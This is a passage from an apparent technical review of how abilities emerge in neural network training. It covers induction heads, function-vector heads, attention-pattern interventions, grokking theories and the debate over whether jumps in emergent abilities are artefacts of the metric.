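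On the original in-context learning score, by contrast, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, neither did much more harm than removing random heads, which is hard to reconcile with the strong effects that Olsson and colleagues found in small attention-only models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested copying in small open models and reports that removing the single strongest induction head had a significant effect in three of them but a weak or insignificant one in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer had an equal or larger effect.

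In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at around the same time. But most of that rise was slow and accompanied the development of function-vector heads, which appeared only at about step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. These timings are rough because they come from only eight checkpoints per model.

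Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which later declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no induction heads that began as function-vector heads. They conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they also consider that these heads may do several jobs at once. Preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still appear would test the conjecture, but they leave that experiment to future work.

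The alternative explanation that Olsson and colleagues took most seriously is that other heads that work together across layers form at the same time as induction heads. Function-vector heads mature too late to account for the early jump. However, Barez and colleagues report that heads that follow grammatical relations can specialise during the same period of training as induction heads. The best evidence against the alternative is still the one-layer model with smeared keys, and no equivalent experiment exists for a large model.

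### One ability, several circuits

The contrast between induction and function vectors suggests that a model may use different mechanisms for the same ability at different stages of training. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) observed this in a small transformer with two attention layers followed by an MLP. They designed a problem that copying cannot solve, which they call in-context meta-learning. It has 64 classes of items, 32 labels and three tasks, each of which assigns labels to the classes differently. The model receives four items with their labels, all from the same task, and must predict the label of a fifth item that is not among the four. It therefore has to infer which task applies and recall the fifth item's label under that task from its weights.

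Accuracy rose in three steps. At first, the model attended only to the fifth item and not to the examples, which left it with three possible labels and accuracy of 30 to 40 percent. Then the first layer began to attend to the labels in the examples, though not to the items they belonged to, and accuracy jumped to about 75 percent. Finally, the first layer began to combine each item with its label, much as a previous-token head would, and the second layer attended to these combinations. Accuracy then reached 100 percent.

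The middle step is puzzling because a label without its item seems to contain little information about the task. Minegishi and colleagues explain it for a simpler version with two tasks, in which every class has its own label and no class occurs twice in a prompt. The fifth item then has two possible labels. If one of them already appears in the examples, it belongs to another item, and the answer must be the other label. With K classes, this happens with probability

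p = 4/(K − 1)

and the model's expected accuracy is (1 + p)/2. For eight classes, elimination raises accuracy from 50 to 79 percent. The researchers trained models whose attention they masked to isolate this circuit, and the measured accuracies closely followed the theory. For 64 classes, though, the same formula gives only 53 percent, so elimination probably explains little of the jump to 75 percent in the main experiment. The labels may have given the model other clues there, for example because some of them are more common in one task than in another.

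When the model had several heads in each layer, different heads could learn different circuits in parallel. Overall accuracy then rose more smoothly, while the measures of the individual circuits still jumped. This fits Nanda and Lieberum's speculation about many small jumps. The sharpness claim can therefore be false for an ability even when the circuits behind it change sharply.

The three steps show that there may be no single circuit behind the ability. They are weaker evidence of cause than they look. The attention patterns change at the same steps as the accuracy, and each pattern fits the accuracy at that stage, but for the full problem this is still only a match in timing.

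### Grammar in masked language models

Chen and colleagues examined more than timing, and they did so in masked language models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token. They trained models with the architecture of BERT, an older Google model, using three seeds. In every run, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, and two changes happened in sequence during that window.

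In the first change, some attention heads abruptly began to attend to words that stand in a direct grammatical relation, such as an adjective and its noun. Chen and colleagues measured this by inferring a sentence structure from the attention weights and counting how often it linked a word to the right partner. In the second, accuracy rose sharply on BLiMP, a test that uses pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, where guessing would score 50 percent.

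The order makes grammatical attention a candidate cause. Chen and colleagues nevertheless had a reason for doubt, because models from different seeds with more of this attention were not generally more capable. They therefore intervened on its formation by adding a term to the training loss:

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(i, j)

L₀ is the ordinary loss, the sum runs over all pairs of grammatically connected words i and j, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two. A positive λ penalises grammatical attention and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

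| Grammatical attention | Ordinary loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

When the penalty applied throughout training, neither the jump in attention nor the later jump in grammatical accuracy clearly appeared. General damage to the models is an unlikely explanation, because the rewarded models had even worse loss and their grammar did not suffer. The results from the rewarded models also show that extra grammatical attention doesn't improve grammar.

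Chen and colleagues call this attention necessary for grammatical abilities, but they also write that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of them, and Barez and colleagues describe the same result as a delay. The penalised models scored 67 percent, keeping about seven tenths of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing. The results best support the narrower claim that grammatical attention produces the abrupt improvement, though much of the ability can develop without it.

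The penalty also had side effects. While it was applied, the loss had a separate early drop at around step 6,000, which suggests that the models had learned an alternative strategy. When the researchers lifted the penalty well after that drop, the usual jump in attention no longer occurred. Lifting it during the drop produced the worst models. Because suppressing one structure had let a competing one take its place, the experiment doesn't simply compare a model with grammatical attention to the same model without it.

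Grammatical attention is a pattern shared by several heads, not a circuit in the strict sense. Chen and colleagues don't trace the steps that lead from it to a correct judgement about a sentence.

### Factual recall

Researchers have a better idea of the steps in recalling facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studies how this mechanism develops in an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters, trained on invented biographies. Each person has six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer, and the same facts recur in varied wording. The researchers tested the model on people from its training data, in wordings it had not seen for them, so it could not succeed by memorising sentences.

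The model first learned which answers are common overall. Its loss then stayed flat at the level an ideal guesser would reach without knowing anything about individual people. The model began to associate people with their attributes only after this plateau. The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data.

According to earlier work on similar models, recall takes place in three steps:

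1. An early attention layer gathers the parts of the name at the name's last token.
2. The MLPs use the combined name to look up what the model has stored about the person.
3. A late attention layer carries the relevant attribute to the position where the answer belongs.

The last step also determines how well the model can learn. Until the late layer attends to the name, most of the gradient from an error in the answer goes to irrelevant words, so the MLPs get little signal for storing the fact. As in the composition argument, the lookup and the attention are each hard to learn without the other.

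To test whether attention was the obstacle, Zucchet and colleagues saved checkpoints of a reference model as it trained. They then trained new models from scratch, replacing their attention patterns throughout training with those that one of the checkpoints produced on the same text. Later checkpoints gave better patterns, except at the very beginning of training, and most of the improvement occurred during the plateau. New models that used patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the reference model attended mainly to the words that reveal which attribute comes next, and less to the name.

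The researchers also considered a statistical explanation: a model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person, which would make the plateau longer when there are more people. But the models with borrowed attention skipped the plateau, so a shortage of examples can't have directly stopped the MLPs from learning. It may still have determined how long the reference model took to learn where to attend.

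This is strong evidence that the development of attention controls when recall begins. It's weaker evidence for the particular circuit, because the researchers replaced every attention pattern in the model at once. Their evidence linking the plateau to the late attention layer is observational. Attention from the answer position to the name rose during the plateau, whereas the step that gathers the name appeared within a few hundred training steps.

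Recurrent networks, which carry information forward from token to token without attention, went through the same three phases even though they can't form this attention circuit. It seems likely that they build an equivalent in some other way, but the phases could instead have a more general cause. The change here is also only partly abrupt, since the model learns the facts gradually once the plateau ends.

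### Patching attention into the previous checkpoint

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to Pythia models trained on real text. The models had 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and each size was trained with ten seeds. The point in training at which an ability appeared varied considerably between seeds, and some of the smaller models never acquired it.

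They tested four abilities, each mainly with a single prompt. For copying, a string appears twice, and the model has to supply the last token of the second copy. For in-context repetition, it has to complete a word that appeared earlier, such as by producing "tion" after "atten". For pattern completion, it has to give the next entry in a numbered list. For indirect object identification, the prompt mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave something away, so the model should name Mary as the recipient. They counted an ability as present when the model gave the right token the highest probability.

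For most of training, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. In the examples that Baherwani and colleagues show, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. They looked for the cause of the jump in four steps:

1. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint with the ability and recorded where each head attended.
2. They ran it through the previous checkpoint, which lacked the ability, and replaced the attention pattern of one head with the recorded pattern. The values that the head copied still came from the earlier checkpoint.
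3. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right token. They left out heads whose attention had merely shifted towards the first token of the prompt, a common pattern that is hard to interpret.
4. They replaced the patterns of up to 16 top-ranked heads together.

Patching these heads recovered most of the ability in the earlier checkpoint, and patching more of them strengthened the effect. For the copying prompt, one of the top heads had gone from attending almost uniformly to attending to the previous token, and another had begun to attend to the token the model should copy. These two heads resemble the two halves of the induction circuit. For indirect object identification, one head had shifted most of its attention from John to Mary.

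If new attention patterns are enough, then the values and MLPs in the earlier checkpoint must already have been good enough to use them, and the attention patterns were the last part to develop. This result agrees with those on factual recall. For abilities that appear in ordinary language-model training, it also comes closest to testing whether a circuit causes the change.

One weakness of the test is that Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery. Patching the 16 heads that help most on a prompt will tend to produce some improvement on it, particularly in a small model. Sixteen heads are a third of the 48 in the 70-million-parameter model, compared with 4 percent of those in the largest model. A stronger test would select the heads on one set of prompts, patch them on another, and compare the result with patching the same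 number of random heads.

The researchers checked whether the same heads were selected for different copying prompts. In seven seeds of the largest model, on average 23 percent of the selected heads were selected for more than one prompt, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance, but this share ranged from 7 to 46 percent. The ability also appeared at different steps for different prompts, so although some of the mechanism is evidently shared, copying doesn't emerge as a single ability.

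An attention pattern can also contain the answer. Once a head in the earlier model attends to "Mary", it only needs to copy the name, because the later model has already identified Mary, not John, as the recipient. The patch therefore shows that the earlier model couldn't attend to the right name, but not that the 16 heads themselves had changed, since a head's attention also depends on its input from earlier layers. The same reservation applies to the borrowed attention in the recall experiment.

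Because natural language has no known correct attention pattern, Baherwani and colleagues also trained transformers on artificial problems that do have one. In the first, the input is 16 bits, and each output bit depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. A model with one layer and eight heads learned this in a series of jumps. The researchers traced one jump to two heads that had just found the right positions for a single output bit. When they added a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions, the model learned the whole problem smoothly and almost at once. In a harder version with eight relevant bits, a model without the bonus made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the model with it converged in under 1,000.

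The second problem uses cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Longer rows led to much longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the attention bonus, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length. More attention heads helped on both problems, perhaps because each head searches for a pattern independently. An architecture called MLP-Mixer, which learns a fixed way of combining positions instead of using attention, learned the bit problem about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the automata. So part of the delay seems to come from the way transformers have to search for positions.

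These experiments do intervene on formation, and they leave little doubt that attention is the bottleneck in the artificial problems. But the correct positions to attend to in those problems are the same for every input, whereas an induction head has to find its target by content. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that attention patterns that depend on content may develop differently. They also note that their language models all had fewer than a billion parameters and that the abilities were elementary, so it's unknown whether the result extends to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

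### Which cases meet the cause claim

Measured against the cause claim, the cases differ widely:

| Change in behaviour | Strongest intervention | Cause claim |
|---|---|---|
| Use of earlier text, small models | Supplying half of the induction circuit | Met |
| Use of earlier text, larger models | Removing heads after training | Plausible, but the intervention didn't affect formation |
| Few-shot learning, larger models | Removing heads after training | Not met; the results conflict, and the timing only coincides |
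| In-context meta-learning | Isolating one circuit in a simplified version | Mostly coincidence in time |
| Grammar in masked language models | Penalising grammatical attention during training | Met for the jump, not for the whole ability |
| Factual recall | Supplying all attention patterns during training | Met for attention in general, not for one circuit |
| Copying and similar abilities in Pythia | Patching attention into the previous checkpoint | Partly met; the patch restores the ability but leaves training unchanged |

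Induction heads in small models are the only case in which researchers both understand the circuit step by step and have intervened on its formation. The interventions for grammar and factual recall are about as strong, but they act on attention across many heads. They support a broader causal claim, that an ability appears abruptly because the model has learned where to attend. This claim may well be true of many abilities, but it is less useful for prediction because researchers can't use it to decide which heads to watch.

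## Whether grokking is the same kind of event

In the cases so far, a circuit and the ability it supports appeared at roughly the same time. Grokking looks similar when measured by accuracy on unseen examples, which stays near chance for a long time and then climbs to almost 100 percent. But researchers who examined a grokking network's internals found that its circuit had been forming for thousands of training steps before the accuracy rose.

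Power, Burda and colleagues discovered the effect in small two-layer transformers trained on tables of arithmetic (*Grokking*, 2022). Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where the numbers start again from 0 after 96. Each number is an arbitrary symbol, so the network isn't given the information that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on half of the table, about 4,650 equations, and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy was almost perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved before step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

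The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. On a task about rearranging five objects, when the training set held 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing 1 percent of the data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 percent. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other changes to training. However, the million-step run used no weight decay, which matters for the explanations below.

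### The circuit behind modular addition

Nanda and colleagues chose a similar task, addition modulo 113, and worked out how the trained network solves it. Their one-layer transformer had four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, with a weight decay of 1. Each step used the whole training set, so a step was also an epoch. The network soon fitted the training pairs, and after about 10,000 epochs its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. All five seeds showed the same pattern.

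The network adds numbers by turning them into angles, like the hours on a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nine is 270 degrees and five is 150, and their sum of 420 degrees is a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. The network then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. Two o'clock scores 1, but one and three o'clock score 0.87, which is a thin margin. The network therefore repeats the calculation at other frequencies, with more degrees per hour. At 150 degrees per hour instead of 30, two o'clock still scores 1, but one and three o'clock score −0.87. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other.

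For inputs a and b, a candidate answer c and a frequency w, the calculation has three steps:

1. The embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers, supply the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these to get cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the corresponding sine.
3. The output weights turn the results into cos(w(a + b − c)) for every c and add up the scores from all frequencies.

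The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 turns per 113 numbers. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2. Removing any one of the five from the network's outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70 percent. The four networks trained from other random seeds learned the same algorithm with different sets of three or four frequencies.

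### The circuit forms before accuracy rises

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could track it through training with two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the outputs, so it shows how well the general circuit would do alone. Excluded loss is the training loss after removing the key frequencies, so it shows how well the network could do from memory. The two measures divide training into three phases:

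| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The sudden improvement on unseen pairs happens during the cleanup phase. By then the network has already learned the general mechanism, and the fastest change is the removal of the memorised answers. The sum of the squared weights falls slowly while the circuit forms and steeply during cleanup, which is consistent with weight decay removing something the network no longer needs.

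A general circuit can grow without changing training loss or, at first, accuracy on unseen pairs. Let g be how strongly the general circuit favours the right answer, and let m be how strongly the memorised part favours whatever answer it gives. On a training pair both favour the right answer, so the network's margin is g + m. On an unseen pair the memorised part favours a wrong answer, so the margin is g − m. Suppose g rises steadily from 0 to 12 while m falls at the same rate from 12 to 0. The margin on training pairs stays at 12, so training loss doesn't change. On unseen pairs the network is wrong until g passes 6 and right from then on. Restricted loss removes m, so it can show the growth of g from the start.

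This sketch oversimplifies by having test loss fall steadily. In the real network, test loss stayed high until cleanup, so the final switch from one solution to the other must speed up.

The circuit was good enough to generalise before the network did, as Nanda and colleagues confirmed by measuring accuracy with only the key frequencies left in, but it was still growing when test accuracy jumped. Restricted loss was still falling during cleanup. In their earlier account, Nanda and Lieberum described the general circuit growing rapidly between about epochs 8,000 and 12,000, overlapping with the removal of memorised answers.

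Both measures also rely on hindsight, because the key frequencies differ between seeds and the researchers read them off the final network. Computing excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest value gave broadly similar curves, but this variant still requires knowing that the network will use this algorithm.

### Grokking as a phase change with limited data

Nanda and Lieberum argued in 2022 that grokking is an ordinary phase change seen when data is limited and training includes regularisation, which is any pressure towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay. In their explanation, the gradients towards a general solution are weak at first because it is composed of parts that must work together. Memorising needs no such coordination, so it happens first. As the network becomes more confident in its memorised answers, its weights grow until the pressure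 to shrink them balances the pressure to lower the loss.

From then on, the network can still improve by storing the same answers with less weight, which regularities in the data make possible. Because a + b equals b + a, for example, it needs to store just over half the sums. This pressure to use less weight produces the general circuit. Once that circuit is strong enough, the memorised answers no longer reduce the loss enough to offset their weight penalty, and weight decay removes them. The explanation assumes that networks can easily learn to memorise, and Nanda and Lieberum acknowledged that they didn't know how networks memorise.

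Their evidence comes from toy tasks in which the abrupt change happens whatever the amount of data. Nanda and colleagues later reported the same experiments:

| Task | Network | Fresh examples at every step | Small fixed training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two five-digit numbers | One layer, with MLP | Both losses drop abruptly together | Grokking with 700 examples |
| Continuing a repeated stretch of random tokens | Two layers, attention only | Both losses drop abruptly together | Grokking with 512 examples |
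| Finding the one token in a list numbered 10 or higher | One layer, attention only | Both losses drop abruptly together | Grokking with 512 examples |

Predicting a repeated stretch of tokens is the most useful case because that task defines induction heads. With fresh sequences, the network goes through a change like the one in language models. If it is instead trained repeatedly on the same 512 sequences, it fits them first and learns to handle new sequences later, which resembles grokking. The task, architecture and training settings are otherwise the same, so the amount of data determines which pattern appears. Nanda and Lieberum noted in 2022 that they had not verified which circuit the network formed, although one attention head can't solve the task alone.

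The task of finding one token fits Nanda and Lieberum's theory awkwardly. The loss also dropped sharply in a one-layer network, so composition applies here only in the broader sense that includes factors within a single head. Nanda and Lieberum also found the size of the addition training set by searching for the point where the general solution is just barely preferable to memorising. The experiments show that researchers can turn a phase change into grokking, but they give little evidence about how often the right conditions occur without such a search.

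These conditions can be narrow. In modular addition, grokking occurred when the network trained on 30 to 50 percent of the pairs. With 60 percent or more it generalised at once, and with 10 or 20 percent it hadn't generalised after 40,000 epochs.

### How the two events differ

The shared task makes a common origin plausible, but the events themselves differ in almost every respect that matters for the five claims:

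| | Induction heads in language models | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| What improves abruptly | Loss on the training text itself | Loss on unseen examples, after training loss is already low |
| Data | Mostly fresh text | The same examples thousands of times |
| State before the jump | No working circuit | A working circuit whose effect memorised answers conceal |
| Role of weight decay | None in the usual explanation | Speeds up the change, and is necessary in some set-ups |
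| Time from circuit to behaviour | Roughly simultaneous | Thousands of epochs in modular addition |

In ordinary language-model training, most text is new to the model, so training loss already measures performance on unseen examples, and the model can't reach low loss by memorizing. With no memorized solution dominating the output, predictions improve as soon as a half-formed induction head begins to work. In grokking, the model already has a solution that fits the training set perfectly, and the general circuit has to become stronger than that solution before performance on unseen examples improves. The delay between the circuit forming and the behaviour changing can therefore be much longer in grokking than with induction heads.

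Grokking in modular addition does not strictly fit the circuit claim, which requires the circuit to form in the same stretch of training as the change in behaviour. The cause claim holds only in part. Ablations show that the final network depends on the trigonometric circuit, but the timing of the jump depends on when memorisation stops dominating. The precursor claim fits grokking better than it fits induction heads, since restricted loss began to fall about 8,000 epochs before test loss dropped. An observer who sees a sudden jump in test accuracy can't tell whether the circuit formed earlier or is taking effect as it forms, so a warning method that works for grokking may give almost no lead time in the second case.

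Weight decay is the least settled of the differences. Nanda and colleagues found that networks did not grok without regularisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. Power and colleagues, however, had observed grokking without weight decay. Training length may explain part of the conflict. Nanda and colleagues usually trained for 40,000 steps, while the network of Power and colleagues had hardly begun to generalise by step 100,000. The tasks and training procedures also differed.

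### Why the network abandons memorised answers

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned the preference for the general solution into a theory that makes predictions. A network chooses the answer with the highest logit, the score that it later converts into a probability. The researchers call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. Training minimises

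L = L₀ + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where L₀ is the ordinary loss, ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. If two circuits both fit the training data, the network lowers L by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other. Grokking then needs a general circuit that is more efficient than memorising but slower to learn.

Varma and colleagues first checked these conditions in a simulation with two ready-made lookup tables, one general and one memorised. The general table never took over when it was less efficient, and there was no delay when the network could learn both tables equally fast. They made one table slower to learn by using a product of two weights, as in the earlier example of composition. They leave open why general circuits develop slowly in real networks. Composition is an obvious possible explanation, which could be tested by supplying one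 finished part of the trigonometric algorithm from the start, as Singh and colleagues did for induction heads.

The theory mainly predicts that there is a critical training set size at which memorising and general circuits are equally efficient. Each additional example gives a memorising circuit more to store, while a general circuit can handle it without storing anything more. Varma and colleagues tested this premise by training networks on random answers, which they could only memorise. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same logits, while networks that relied on the trigonometric circuit did not.

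They then looked for two effects that nobody had reported. The first, ungrokking, is a return to memorising when a network that already generalises continues training on a small subset of its data. The theory predicts this below the critical size, where memorising needs smaller weights than generalising. As the subset got smaller, test accuracy fell sharply from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The fall came at almost the same subset size whatever the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because weight decay affects both circuits in the same way. The result also held for several other tasks.

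In semi-grokking, a network trained on a dataset near the critical size improves late but only partway. The researchers trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly did this, including one that ended at 83 percent test accuracy. This is weaker evidence than ungrokking because the theory allows for semi-grokking but doesn't require it, and the researchers suspect that many of these networks would have generalised fully with more training.

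Ungrokking is hard to explain if grokking is just the late completion of a circuit. The network lost the ability even though the circuit was complete and no new example contradicted what it had learned, so the general solution lasts only while the training conditions favour it.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, put the emphasis on the size of the weights alone. In their account, a network with large weights can fit the training set in many ways, but solutions that generalise lie near a particular smaller size, w_c. A network that starts with weights of size w₀ above w_c quickly fits the data and then drifts inward as weight decay shrinks it. If weight decay has strength γ and nothing else moves the weights, the wait is about

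t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

Halving the weight decay should double the time a network takes to generalise. In a small test network whose initial weights were twice the usual size, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay. Weight decay did not affect the time to fit the training data.

Liu and colleagues used this to produce grokking where it doesn't normally happen. They trained an image classifier on 1,000 handwritten digits instead of 60,000 and enlarged its initial weights, and test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted the training set. A network reading film reviews, with initial weights six times the usual size, fitted 1,000 reviews within 100 steps and began to generalise at about step 1,000, though less sharply. A third network, trained on properties of molecules, also generalised late. Keeping the weights small nearly eliminated grokking on an arithmetic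 task. Researchers can therefore create or remove the delay by changing the size of the initial weights, without knowing anything about the circuit.

A counterexample to weight size as a general explanation comes from Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They observed grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay, while the weights grew. Their alternative starts from lazy training, in which a network fits the data while its internal features, the quantities it computes from the input, stay almost as they were at the start. Its output then approximately follows

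f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

where w₀ stands for the initial weights themselves, not their size. The network is only finding the best combination of features it happened to begin with. In rich training, the features themselves change to suit the task. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits the training set lazily, with features that suit the task badly, and only later learns better ones.

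In their simplest example, a two-layer network learns a quadratic function of D inputs. This takes on the order of D² examples with fixed features, but only on the order of D if the network learns features. For 100 inputs, the two figures are roughly 10,000 and 100. When the number of examples falls between them, the lazy solution fits the training data but fails on new data, although the network could find a better solution by learning features. Multiplying the network's output by a larger constant makes training lazier, because smaller changes in the weights are enough to fit the data. This lengthened the delay before the network generalized, and a smaller constant removed it. Changing the constant also made grokking gradually disappear in the one-layer transformer from Nanda and colleagues' study.

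On this view, the enlarged initial weights in *Omnigrok* delayed generalisation because they made training lazy. The change in features could also be the formation of a circuit, described in other terms. If so, the account supports the connection with induction heads. But the circuit's complexity does not determine the delay, because the same transformer learning the same task can grok or generalise promptly depending on its output scale.

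Theoretical work in 2025 has mostly followed this approach. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives two phases of training: a fast one that ends at the lazy solution and a slow one that moves towards the rich solution. It treats weight decay as triggering or speeding up the slow phase, which would explain why grokking can happen without weight decay but usually comes later and less sharply. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simplified linear networks first, describes grokking as a special case of a badly initialised network. Its remedies include smaller initial weights and larger target values. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that the correlation between weight size and grokking is well established but the causal relationship remains unclear.

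Each account has trouble explaining a result that another explains. Efficiency under weight decay cannot explain grokking without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits. The lazy-to-rich account does not obviously explain ungrokking, because a network that has learned good features does not return to its starting point when it begins to memorise. The accounts are compatible if efficiency determines which solution the network ends up with and laziness determines how long it takes to get there.

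Neither of them needs a circuit with several parts, and delayed generalisation may not need one either. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found delayed generalisation in linear regression, which has no layers to join and no features to learn, and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. They also induced grokking on arithmetic data by adding irrelevant inputs. Delayed generalisation alone is therefore poor evidence that a circuit has formed, although one did form in modular addition.

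### Grokking in large-scale pretraining

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, lacks the conditions that produced grokking in these experiments. Nanda and Lieberum thought grokking was probably not relevant to large models, because these models rarely see the same data twice. In the toy tasks, fresh data removed the gap between training and test loss, and Kumar and colleagues state that grokking is impossible with unlimited data. Varma and colleagues' explanation of a sharp transition requires just two groups of circuits, one fast and one slow, but they say a language model has many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies.

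These arguments apply to the model as a whole, and there may be local exceptions. Some passages recur many times in any large collection of text, and a model might memorise the answers to one kind of question before it learns the rule behind them.

To establish a case of grokking, researchers would have to compare the model's performance on particular training examples with its performance on unseen examples of the same kind. A benchmark score that rises after training loss has levelled off isn't enough, because the benchmark may require skills that those training texts don't, such as following a question format. Sorting texts by how early the model fitted them doesn't solve this problem, because easily predicted texts will be in the early group whether or not the model memorised them, and a harder benchmark will then appear to lag behind. Evidence of a hidden circuit would be more convincing.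 If removing the memorised part of the model's output improved its answers to unseen questions before its ordinary accuracy rose, the resemblance to modular addition would go beyond the shape of the learning curves.

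## Whether the jumps are produced by the metric

The shape of a learning curve depends partly on how researchers score the model. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number and gets a point only when every digit is right. It can improve from five correct digits to eight with hardly any change in its score, and then appear to learn the task all at once. Researchers don't need a circuit to explain such a jump, because the model itself improved gradually.

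The dispute began with jumps between models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In their examples, performance stays near chance as models grow and then rises well above it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, accuracy on three-digit addition jumped at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues labelled 67 of the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests, as emergent.

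Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. In their account, the error rate per token falls smoothly as models get larger, and the metric makes this steady improvement look sudden.

### What exact match does to steady progress

Exact match gives credit only when the whole answer is right. If an answer has k tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, the chance of success is

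P(exact match) = p^k

For an answer of ten tokens:

| Probability of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 removes four of the five mistakes, yet about two thirds of the answers still fail. The much smaller step from 0.9 to 0.99 then raises success from 35 to 90 percent. The average number of wrong tokens, k(1 − p), falls linearly as p rises, so a metric that counts mistakes would show steady progress. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes aren't independent and use the formula as an approximation.

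To bring in model size, they assume that the loss per token follows a power law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. The probability of a token is e to the power of minus its loss, so the chance of success becomes

P(exact match) = exp(−k(N/c)^α)

In this formula, raising k has the same effect as raising c. A longer answer therefore moves the whole curve to the right on the usual logarithmic axis of model size, without making it steeper. For an answer of any length, the loss per token must fall by a factor of about 22 for success to rise from 10 to 90 percent. Scoring by exact match therefore explains why progress goes unseen for so long, but the rise looks abrupt only if the loss falls quickly as models grow, or if researchers have tested few models of intermediate size.

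A small test set makes the early progress even harder to see, because a low but growing success rate looks like complete inability. A model that succeeds 0.1 percent of the time has about a 90 percent chance of failing every question on a 100-question test. Researchers would need 10,000 questions to expect ten successes.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey that disputes the critique, cites accuracies on three-digit addition of 1 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent for one with 13 billion and 80 percent for one with 175 billion. If each answer has three digits and mistakes are independent, the models got about 22, 43 and 93 percent of the digits right. By this rough measure, accuracy per digit rose more slowly during the jump to 80 percent than in the step before it, by 13 percentage points per doubling of model size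 compared with 19.

### The experiments behind the critique

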